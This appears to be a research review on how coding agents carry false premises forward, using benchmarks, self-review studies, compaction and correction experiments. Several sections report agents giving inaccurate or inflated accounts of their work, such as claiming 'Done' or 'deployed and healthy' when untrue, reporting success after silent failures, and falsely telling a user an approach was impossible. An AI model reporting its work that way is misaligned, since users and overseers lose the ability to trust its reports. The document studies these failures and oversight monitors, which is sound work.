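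| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after its own silent miss | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

The request is the same in both columns, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. The author of the code differs, but that alone made a difference of only about a point. The interval for Claude Fable 5 includes zero, so the effect is well supported only for the other two models.

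In this comparison, the runs after a silent miss continued the conversation in which the agent had made the mistake, so its own earlier messages could have caused the later failures. Cuadron and Gupta checked this by putting the same broken files into a fresh conversation. This brought no real improvement, as the failure rate on the next request rose by 4.1 points for Claude Fable 5 and 0.4 for Kimi K3, and fell by 1.2 for GPT-5.6.

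Errors can therefore compound without a long conversation, as they would for a fresh agent that found the lock in the shop's payment code.

The effect also showed up when the next request didn't touch the code from the missed request. The difference was between 14 and 26 points, though this came from few cases and the intervals were very wide. A new change can depend on code it doesn't modify, so not planning to work on a file again is a poor reason to skip a check.

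### How many silent misses are false premises?

An agent can fail to fulfill a request without believing anything false, for example by overlooking a sentence or getting a calculation wrong. Two language models sorted the 4,787 failures by cause. In their final labels, 31% of the failures came from regressions and 18% from requirements that the agent left out.

The share of silent misses that come from a false premise is unknown. The paper's figures for the closest category, "unverified assumptions", conflict. A chart puts it at 19% of failures, but the first model placed such cases in a mixed category that made up only 4.4%, and the second model's corrections could have added at most 78 cases, for a total of no more than about 6%. No person checked the labels, and in an earlier round two models chose the same cause for only 55% of failures.

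The categories also overlap, because a false premise can cause a regression. One of the projects is cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels a programmer places above a function to change what it does. Each one turned the function into a command, even when used alone. GPT-5.6 wrote them correctly. Request 9 asked that programmers be able to stack all three on one function, but didn't mention using one alone.

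Now in a new conversation, GPT-5.6 sensibly looked for older behaviour that it should preserve. The project's history showed only that the decorators were new, but GPT-5.6 took this to mean that nothing depended on them and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that two of the three no longer created a command on their own, tested the stacked form, and submitted. The test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 now failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. Four other models broke the same two tests.

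### Tests that share the mistake

Agents do test their work. They ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but 59% of the silent misses followed a clean run. Submissions after a clean run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, which implies roughly 9% for those without one. (Agents may test harder requests more thoroughly, so this doesn't measure what a test run is worth.)

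One reason is that the same agent writes the code and the test, often from the same belief. Let B be the claim that a race condition causes the double charges. By Bayes' rule, a passing test changes the odds of B like this:

P(B | pass) / P(not B | pass) = [P(pass | B) / P(pass | not B)] × [P(B) / P(not B)]

The shop's two-thread test passes either way, so both probabilities in the first bracket are close to 1 and the odds barely change. A test that delivers the same notification twice would show that the shop keeps no record of processed events. But that test supplies its own notifications, so only the log can show what the payment provider sends.

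Writing the tests before the code, from the request alone, doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent can misread the request. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites this way and ran them on the developers' correct solution. Only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted it. Claude Fable 5's suites rejected 13% of wrong solutions and GLM-5.2's rejected 84%, but these figures come from at most 20 projects per model.

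Old tests can also introduce a false premise. While working on lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, Claude Fable 5 noticed two failing tests that were unrelated to its request. They expected a colon after a name. Earlier requests in the chain had asked for the name without a colon, but the agent no longer had those conversations. It assumed the tests were right and added the colon. All 87 tests then passed, but the change had undone work from two earlier requests. The benchmark partly caused this mistake by keeping the updated tests hidden, whereas a careful team would have updated the visible ones.

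Sometimes the agent's own test output had already shown the problem. In at least 43 of 300 silent misses from an earlier set of runs, a test that failed in the hidden check had also failed, and been named in the output, when the agent last ran it.

### Wrong rules that raise no error

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) studied mistakes in business software that produce no error message, such as refunding the wrong customers. The researchers set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program firms use to manage orders, stock, purchases and staff records. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty tasks with company rules attached. The agents worked by writing and running their own scripts, and the researchers then compared the company's database with the correct end state.

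Odoo raised an error when a script used a wrong field name or sent badly formed data, so the agent could fix it, but it raised no error when a script broke a company rule or chose an expensive supplier. The agents almost always reported success, whatever the result.

In one task, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It reasoned that boards with water damage must be in a fridge, so it searched the stock records for a fridge and found nothing. The boards were in the warehouse with everything else. The search ran without errors, but its empty result should have made the agent doubt that the boards were in a fridge. Instead, the agent concluded that someone had already thrown them away.

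Other failures in the study had different causes. When told to buy only from American vendors, the agent selected companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a field for the country. It understood the rule but implemented it badly. In a scheduling task, it ignored a rule that days off had to be consecutive. All three kinds of failure look the same from outside, because the script finishes and the agent reports that the job is done.

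This is a small study of 2025 models, and Ivanov and colleagues don't report how often the agents wrongly claimed success. They also gave the agents very little documentation, which encourages guessing. But the asymmetry doesn't depend on the model. The shop's two-second rule for refunds would run without an error with any agent, and the customers it misses would be the first to notice.

### Architecture

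A mistaken belief about a system's design ought to be among the most damaging, because so much code comes to depend on it. Several benchmarks from 2026 follow a codebase through successive changes, so one might expect them to show this.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The agent starts from an empty folder, chooses how to structure its code, and extends that code at each later stage, again without the earlier conversations. In one problem, it first builds a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds two more programming languages and the fifth adds another three, so an agent that designed its first version only for Python has a lot to rewrite.

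The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% without counting the tests from earlier stages. The structure of the code usually got worse as well. Orlanski and colleagues gave each function f a weight

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC its number of lines. They then calculated how much of the total weight sat in functions with more than ten paths. This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects they examined. Telling three of the models to write a plan first produced less tangled code but didn't stop the decline, and the share of stages passed fell by 3.6 points on average.

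The agent that built a search tool around Python acted on a false premise only if it believed that no other language would be requested later. It may just have done what the first request asked. The study also doesn't compare the same later stage on a good and a bad structure, so it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the early design.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap in its evidence. The study replayed 98 larger pieces of work from the histories of seven projects. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. The agents kept adding features steadily but couldn't keep the old ones working, and early bugs spread to the tasks that depended on them. Since the agents carried correct and incorrect work forward together, the scores would not distinguish an unsuitable design from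 an ordinary bug.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent write new ones, which had to pass the same tests as the originals. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on each version. The agent did worse on the agent-written code in twelve of the sixteen comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, and as well or better in the other four.

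Changes in how the agent's code handled bad input or errors were a better sign of trouble than the usual measures of complexity, which didn't predict it. For instance, the agent's code might return an empty value where the original had raised an error. When only one of the two versions succeeded, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high if there was such a change. These changes amount to small, unstated assumptions about what the rest of the program expects, and the existing tests didn't catch them. But Patel and colleagues could link the change to the failing test in only about a fifth of the cases they examined.

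Their gap is larger than the average gap of one point that Cuadron and Gupta found. The models were older, and passing a project's existing tests is probably a weaker guarantee than passing hidden tests written for each request.

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of a false architectural premise. A test could start with two working versions of the same program, one designed around a true belief about the system and one around a false belief, and give both the same later requests. Until someone runs that test, the claim that architectural mistakes are the most damaging kind rests on experience with human software projects.

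### Deciding what to check first

Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run a change, or try the feature, before asking for anything that builds on it. Depending on the model, between 9% and 26% of their chains of requests contained a failure after five requests, and between 25% and 48% did after ten.

Few people will check every change with equal care. As with the agent's riskiest assumptions, a change needs a check before the next request if later work relies on it and it could fail without an error. That later work may come several requests after the change. In the chains, 73% of requests after the first used a function, class or module that an earlier request had introduced, but only 29% used one from the request immediately before.

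A change whose effects are hard to undo should also be checked straight away, even if nothing else will build on it. Restoring last week's code doesn't return a customer's money or recover deleted records. A renamed button can wait for the general check done every few requests.

The user should write down the expected result before looking at the agent's tests, and take the check's input from somewhere other than the agent, such as a real log, a customer complaint or the company's written rules. An agent can run the check as long as it didn't choose what counts as passing.

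The user should then rerun the checks from earlier requests. In 38.5% of the first failures in a chain, every test of the new feature passed and only older behaviour broke. Of all the first failures that broke older behaviour, about a third broke something from five or more requests back. Rerunning checks is easier if each accepted change leaves a permanent test in the project. When Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests where the agents could see them, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data. Some of that gain may have come from hints in the tests about names and conventions. Such tests are also quick to run, and the median check in the benchmark took 16 to 17 seconds.

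Nobody has compared this way of choosing with checking everything or checking at random. In the shop, it would select the lock at turn 1 and the refund module at turn 4. To check the lock, the user could replay a day of recorded notifications through the handler in the provider's test mode and compare the number of charges with the number of orders. Event 4417 would appear twice and produce one extra charge. To check the refund module, the user could feed in the orders that customers had complained about and see that the module misses most of them. Both checks would work even if the user didn't suspect the race condition.

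## Asking the agent to review its own work

The checks in the shop need real notifications and somebody to compare the numbers. A user can instead ask the agent, "Are you sure this is right?", which takes almost no effort. How useful the answer is depends on where the user asks and what kind of mistake there is to find.

### The same patch, rated in different places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and then rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be wrong, and used the official tests to determine which were right. The model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in a user message.

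The results are in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

The model ranked about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order when it used a new conversation, and about eleven in a hundred when it did so in the same reply. These figures seem to come only from GPT-5's patches, although the other models in the study showed the same bias in at least some settings.

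The inflation fell mainly on wrong code. Ratings of correct patches rose less, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own earlier work. So the bias seems to occur only when the model really wrote the code. Naming the author usually changed ratings by less than half a point out of ten, and a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably reduce the bias, though both of these results come from ratings of security risk, not correctness. The researchers tested only short exchanges about a single patch, so the size of the bias after six turns about a payment lock is unknown.

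### Auditing a claim the model has already made

Tsui measured a similar failure in models that weren't asked for a rating, a blind spot for mistakes in their own replies. It also appears in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when a trivially wrong answer was in the user's message, but only 42.7% of the time when the same mistake was in its own reply. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

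In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning and name any mistake. They then repeated the test with a copy of the false step in a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements significantly raised how often the model named and rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

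For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, putting the copy of the claim in a stored memory raised the share from 16.7% to 70%. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain didn't come just from drawing attention to the claim. A general warning that the model's previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the share to 3.3%.

The final answers hardly changed, because the models often recalculated the right number without mentioning the wrong one. This is harmless in a single calculation, but in a coding session the false statement would stay in the context for later turns to use.

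The results cover 30 problems per combination, chosen because the model had failed to correct itself without being asked, and none involved code. Still, they suggest that a user should quote a specific claim back to the agent, such as "two threads are charging the same order", and ask whether it is true, because "check your work" leaves the agent to find the claim by itself. The list of assumptions the agent made before its first edit is a good source of claims to quote.

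### Reviewing finished work in a new conversation

Reviewing work in a new conversation doesn't always find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors. It found 27.1% of the errors in a fresh session and 28.3% with a single review in the original session. Reviewing a second time in the original session was significantly worse than using a fresh one, with an F1 score of 21.7% against 28.6%. This is a small study by one author, who had to exclude some unverifiable records. But it fits with Khullar and colleagues' result, because the model hadn't made the planted errors itself and so would be less likely to judge them leniently.

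Cuadron and Gupta ran a much larger test on code that agents had submitted as finished. For each of ten models, they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. Each review started in a fresh environment. The reviewer wasn't told which model had written the code, but it could write and run tests.

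The verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Seven of the models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each reviewer judged both halves correctly in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

Even Claude Opus 5.5, which did best, would tell a user little. It accepted 77% of wrong implementations and rejected 7.8% of correct ones. If 8.6% of changes are wrong, which is how often requests in the benchmark brought a new failure, then

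P(wrong | accepted) = (0.086 × 0.77) / (0.086 × 0.77 + 0.914 × 0.922) ≈ 0.073

An approval lowers the chance of a mistake from 8.6% to 7.3%. A rejection raises it to about 22%, so nearly four rejections in five would be false alarms. (This is a rough calculation, since the requests in the review were probably harder than average.)

Some leniency towards a model's own work remained after the fresh start. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of other models'. This may be because a model recognises its own style, or because it fills a gap in the request the same way when writing the code and when reviewing it.

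The GPT models were also about twice as likely to reject other models' correct code, so they were harsher on other models' work without being noticeably better at telling right from wrong. This weakens the case for using a different model as the reviewer. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a test on just 12 GitHub issues, review by another company's model didn't change whether any patch passed the hidden tests.

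### How 0.99 and 53% can both be right

Reviewers gave different kinds of answer in the two experiments. AUROC measures only the order of the ratings. A reviewer that rates a wrong patch 7 and a correct one 9 has ordered them perfectly, but it might still accept both. This difference may explain some of the gap between 0.99 and 53%.

The choice of code probably matters more. The models in Khullar and colleagues' study wrote each patch in a single pass, so many of the failures may have been obvious. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the agent that wrote the wrong code had already decided it was finished, usually after running tests, so the remaining mistakes were ones an agent had already missed once.

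The pairing also removed a clue. When the correct and wrong patches answer different issues, a model can do fairly well by rating patches for hard issues lower. It can't do this when both implementations answer the same request.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches from the SWE-bench family. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels marked 55 of them as wrong. The reviewers worked in a fresh environment with the issue and the project, and they could run tests. They accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% to 51% at high effort. In 315 reviews of correct patches, they rejected only 27.

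More effort therefore helped, at least for Opus and Haiku, where the difference was statistically supported. But the researchers conclude that none of the settings makes the review a strong gate against bad changes. Two of the three work for a company whose coding tool puts every change through a review like this, so they had no obvious motive to play down its value.

For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. When the researchers excluded those patches, they could no longer show that more effort helped any of the models. Thinking longer doesn't let a reviewer reliably enforce a requirement that nobody has given it.

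Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had the same difficulty. They ran working tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but in only 2% to 13% of the pairs of implementations did the wrong one fail the tests and the correct one pass. Some of the wrong implementations broke behaviour that was specified in an earlier request and may not have been mentioned in the current request.

A new conversation removes the earlier exchange and therefore much of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it adds no information about what the code should do. In the shop example, a fresh reviewer given the request "add a lock to stop the race condition" will find a lock that works and a test that passes, and could reasonably approve both.

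### Giving the reviewer something to check

Giving a reviewer more material isn't enough if the reviewer can't test it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used older or smaller models to review patches by GPT-5.4. The most common failure in those patches was leaving something out.

One task was to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a database filter. The agent added a check that the value was in the list (True, False), along with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. The patch changes the right line and looks complete, so to find the bug, someone has to think of trying 1.

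In a first set of 32 runs, the smallest reviewer saw only the patch and accepted all nine patches that had omissions. Reviewers then received an organised but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and what might be missing. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in that set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

When given the results of the official tests, two of the six reviewers classified all 122 remaining runs correctly. The same tests defined the right answers, so this is less impressive than it sounds, but it shows that even a modest model can use a decisive result when given one.

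Producing such results automatically is harder. Guo and colleagues had a model write tests and kept only those that failed on the original code, since a test for missing behaviour should fail until that behaviour is added. The system caught 76% of defects in GPT-5.4's patches but also rejected 66% of acceptable patches, mostly when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to give an opinion.

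### When "done" becomes the next premise

Users often judge an agent's work from its closing report, and a later agent may have little other information. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions in public projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%).

They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The sample leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the share among all errors may differ.

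Many of these claims came with real work and evidence. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after pushing a fix. The health check was real, but it was of the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.

A third agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. When the user tried it, it hung. The agent's test covered only the mock client, but the user needed to know whether the plugin would start with the real program.

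A false report can also end up in the project's files. One agent created four to-do files and reported that pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The wrong count was also in a status file, which the agent corrected after the user questioned the number. A new agent reading the file before then would have had no reason to doubt it. In the shop, a false "double charges fixed" in a progress note would do more harm than a wrong count, because the next agent would look elsewhere for the cause of any new complaint.

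Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often later work relies on a false report. After a user objected, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were 3 turns and 5.6 minutes.

Models are much better at checking a report against the record of the work than at judging finished code. When given the record and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra flagged 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were right. A version guided by the researchers' categories flagged 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were right. The researchers warn that their annotations may contain some of the same errors as the detector's results. The advantage still makes sense because the record shows which command the agent ran and on which version, whereas code seldom shows what its user wanted.

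### Setting up the review

The evidence favours separate reviews of the code and of the report, each in a new conversation, though nobody has tested the two together.

A reviewer checking the code should see the symptom in the user's words, the required behaviour with a few expected results, the proposed change, the whole project and the raw evidence, which in the shop example is the server log and the customers' complaints. The user could write, "Customers have paid twice for one order. Here are a proposed change and last week's log. Would this change have prevented those charges? Show me the entries you relied on."

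The user should not show the reviewer the original conversation, the agent's summary or its explanation of why the change works. The user can mention the race condition later, as a claim to test. Withholding it at first is partly a precaution, since none of these experiments compared reviewers who were given a false diagnosis with reviewers who weren't.

A new conversation may not keep the false premise out, because the reviewer would still receive CLAUDE.md's rule about the payment lock as an instruction. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models adopted a false claim from a stored memory 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time when told to treat the memory as true and not verify it. It is safer to remove any unverified rule from the file before the review.

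If the reviewer objects, it should provide an input that makes the code fail, and run the code on that input. Without a failing input, the objection is a reason to investigate but not yet to change the code. The user should settle any disagreement over what the code is supposed to do, because another model's opinion can't settle it.

For the report, the reviewer needs the trajectory and should match each claim to the command or output that supports it. Some claims need a new run or a look at the live system:

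| Claim in the report | Can reading settle it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Every function that charges a card takes the lock" | Mostly | Search the code for every call that charges a card |
| "All tests pass" | No | Rerun them on the current version and read the full output |
| "The handler now replies within the deadline" | No | Time it under a realistic number of notifications |
| "The fix is live" | No | Compare the version running on the server with the one containing the fix |
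| "Double charges have stopped" | No | Count charges per order in the live records since the release |

Until somebody has done these checks, the progress note should read "lock added, effect on double charges not checked", so that the next agent doesn't assume the lock stopped them.

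## Correcting a session that has gone wrong

Suppose the shop's user searches the log after turn 6 and finds event 4417 twice. The user can tell the agent it was wrong and carry on, cut part of the conversation, start a new one, or restore an earlier version of the code. The first three change what the model reads, while the last changes the files, so a user will often need more than one.

Correcting the agent in the same conversation takes the least effort, but the old explanation stays in the context and the model may return to it. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check 729 GPT-5.2 replies to messages from real chats for context pollution, and it flagged 104 (14%). The most common problem (39 cases) was that GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or asked for something different.

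### How much of the history to keep

The same study tested what happens when the earlier answers are missing. Four models answered the user's messages from 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, some of them about code, with either the full history or a reduced version. GPT-5 then compared the answers for quality and staying on topic. The table counts the models whose answers with the reduced history were as good as with the full history, or worse by no more than the study's fairly generous margin.

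| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last message and answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, without the answers | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

So much could be removed partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own, and partly because old answers can do harm. In one chat, the user had received code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a different method. When the model could see the earlier answer, it copied a UMAP setting, the Jaccard distance, into the new code and caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that answer was removed.

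Other messages depend on an earlier answer. One user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without its earlier answer, the model can't identify which reference the user meant. Messages like this probably account for most of the drop in quality when all the answers were missing.

Huang and colleagues replaced the old answers with unrelated text of the same length to check that the answers' content, rather than their length, was causing the pollution. The pollution disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can hardly carry over an error from an answer that is no longer in its context. They also didn't report how often the pollution would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

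The quality scores depend on GPT-5's judgement. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. The earlier answers in the main test came from the original chats, so the models were mostly continuing another model's work. When they continued their own, leaving out the answers often made little difference. The tests also used ordinary chats, whereas a coding agent's history includes command results that it may need again.

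### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research, describes AC3, a method that uses a second model, an analyser, to choose what to keep from a conversation. Before the assistant replies, the analyser reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with that description. If it finds a problem, the version of AC3 called Reset replaces the conversation with the description, a record of the work the analyser judged correct, and the latest message.

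On split instructions of the kind Laban and Hayashi used, Reset raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7% on database queries and from 83.0% to 92.0% on code. Just removing the assistant's answers brought the database score to 69.2%.

The analyser had to be kept from seeing the assistant's messages. In a small test on difficult coding problems, adding its analysis to the conversation raised the score from 16% to 53%. When the analyser could also see the assistant's messages, the score fell to 11%, and instructing it to ignore them didn't close the gap. Each figure comes from one run on 19 problems, but scores also dropped sharply on maths and database questions. This is a reason to be wary of asking the old agent to write the handover note when starting again.

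AC3 did not help in τ²-bench, where the agent diagnoses telephone faults by running tools. Three models solved 68% to 79% of the tasks with the full history and 58% to 72% with Reset, which was limited to a few uses per conversation. That difference could be chance. Removing all of the assistant's messages also removed the test results, so the models repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps and solved none of the tasks.

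Reset also doesn't separate good work from bad. It removed a planted false statement in 123 of 126 conversations, but it kept only 5 of 66 tracked passages from the assistant's own work. Its gains come from restating the request.

The method assumes that the user's messages are right. In the shop example, a faithful description of the request would still begin with the race condition, so the user has to correct the diagnosis before anyone rebuilds the conversation around it. Rewinding, which means returning to an earlier message and dropping everything after it, has the same problem. The user has to rewind to before turn 1 to remove their theory, because a rewind to turn 3 would keep it. The user should also check whether the product's rewind restores the files as well as the messages.

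### How a summary turns a guess into a fact

Compaction is a poor way to remove a false premise, because the summary is likely to keep the lock as a key decision without mentioning that nobody checked the reason for it.

AC3 tested ordinary summaries as a comparison, telling a model to condense the conversation faithfully without asking it to look for mistakes. None of the model's 340 summaries flagged an error by the assistant, so a faithful summary can still pass on the conversation's errors. On the database queries, accuracy was 53.3% with one summarising call per turn and 47.7% with two, compared with 56.1% for the full history.

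According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), agents including Codex, Claude Code and Cursor build each new summary on the previous one rather than on the original conversation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents in the spring and found that only Gemini CLI checked its own summary. Even a careful check would mainly show whether the summary matches the conversation, so it could miss a false premise that both contain.

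A summary can also make something look more or less certain than it was. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a session in which an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had found a way to do exactly what its user asked. After a compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The decision was stated only in the model's reasoning, which the harness hadn't shown to the summariser.

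They reran the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. Their own method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, and removes tool outputs and reasoning. The agent kept to its plan about twice as often with this method as with the standard summary or another extension. It kept to the plan in all 15 runs with compaction switched off.

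This is one case, and its plan was good. A method that preserves plans so well would presumably preserve the payment lock too. It might even make the problem worse, because it keeps what the agent said about the log but drops the log lines themselves, although the agent can search for them again. The method's message after compaction does include an instruction to "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence". Removing this guidance made no significant difference to whether the agent kept its plan, and the study didn't test whether the guidance helps an agent reject a false one.

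The correction itself may be lost when the conversation is compacted into a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In a separate benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two.

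If the user says "Stop treating this as a race condition" only in the chat, the next compaction could remove that correction. The mistaken lock would still be in a file, where the agent can read it again at any time. It is safer to also write the correction in the project's notes, and to start a fresh conversation instead of compacting the old one.

### What to tell the agent

Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a mistake from the code. Cuadron and Gupta showed that agents given the same broken files in a new conversation did no better on the next request. They also tested how agents respond when told that their work is wrong.

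In one paper, researchers followed up a silent miss by telling the agent, in the same conversation, that external verification had failed and that it should fix the project to meet the previous request. They gave no details. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their misses in one round, which the paper describes as "a third to a half". For two of the models, the researchers also tried repeating the message and adding the names of the failing tests.

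| Message in the same conversation | Misses repaired by GPT-5.6 | By Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| The same message, up to three times | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| The same message, up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| "Verification failed" and the names of the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as rejecting its work three times without giving details. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the fact that a failing test contradicts the agent's belief about what it built, while a rejection without details leaves that belief in place. This is consistent with the earlier replay experiment, in which agents usually repaired a defect once somebody had corrected the claim that led to it.

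A successful repair seems to undo a mistake's effect on later work. On the next request, agents failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repaired mistake and 23% to 31% after an unrepaired one. The repaired mistakes were probably the easier ones, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

Test names help even more in a fresh conversation, where Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its misses after the bare message and 44.5% when it also received the test names. GPT-6.1 repaired 12.6% and 37.1%, respectively. For both models, four rounds of bare rejection led to far fewer repairs than providing the test names did.

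A fresh start also has a drawback, because an agent that has lost the conversation must first work out what the code was supposed to do. Given the test names, GPT-5.6 repaired 46.4% of its misses in the old conversation but 28.2% in a new one, and Kimi K3's rates were 46.8% and 32.5%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of misses weren't the same. For an ordinary bug, it makes sense to stay in the conversation and show the agent the failing result. If the user and the agent have repeated a false diagnosis for six turns, a fresh conversation is probably better, provided that the first message supplies the evidence.

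A repair can break code that already worked. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 worked from test names in a fresh conversation, they broke a previously passing test in about 12% of rounds, compared with 7% and 5% respectively after the bare message, because they changed more code. The user should therefore rerun the older checks after any correction.

### Corrections during a run

A monitor can send such messages without waiting for the user. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta uses with its own coding agent. At fixed intervals, a second model reads the trajectory so far and checks for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and repeated tool errors. If it finds any, it inserts advice, hidden from the user, into the agent's context. The researchers had found at least one of these problems in 29% of about 43,000 earlier sessions.

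The agent recovered in 90.9% of cases where the monitor intervened once and in 79.1% of cases where it intervened several times. An agent counted as recovered if a language model, given the next 15 steps, classified them as showing progress without the same misbehaviour. A recovered agent may still have failed to solve the task. Some agents would have recovered without help, and the researchers noticed cases where the advice arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

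Comparisons with a control group show smaller effects. In one experiment, the monitor inspected some sessions without giving advice. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of inspections in those sessions, compared with 15.1% in sessions where it gave advice, a reduction of about a fifth. In a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens.

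Among the failures the researchers examined by hand, the most common reason (37%) was that the agent ignored the advice. A false premise from the user would be even harder for this monitor to handle, because an agent that adds the requested lock is following its instructions. If the agent instead searched the log for another cause, the monitor might even direct it back to adding the lock.

### When the correction is wrong

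Agents also need to withstand false corrections. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, two models received "verification failed" after their work had passed. They resubmitted the same code only about 1% of the time and almost always changed something that wasn't broken.

False alarms, in which a correct submission was rejected, did little harm when the conversation continued, because fewer than 2% of them broke the code. In fresh conversations, 3.5% to 11.4% of them did when one correct submission in ten was rejected. Rejecting one in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points in the continuing conversations, but rejecting half erased most of the gain from true alarms.

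CAVE-BENCH, introduced in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), has 365 tasks in which the agent's work, or earlier work that it takes over, is known to be correct but is then blamed for a later fault. The project contains the reasons for the work, but the agent can't access the fact that would settle the matter, which might be on another company's dashboard. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

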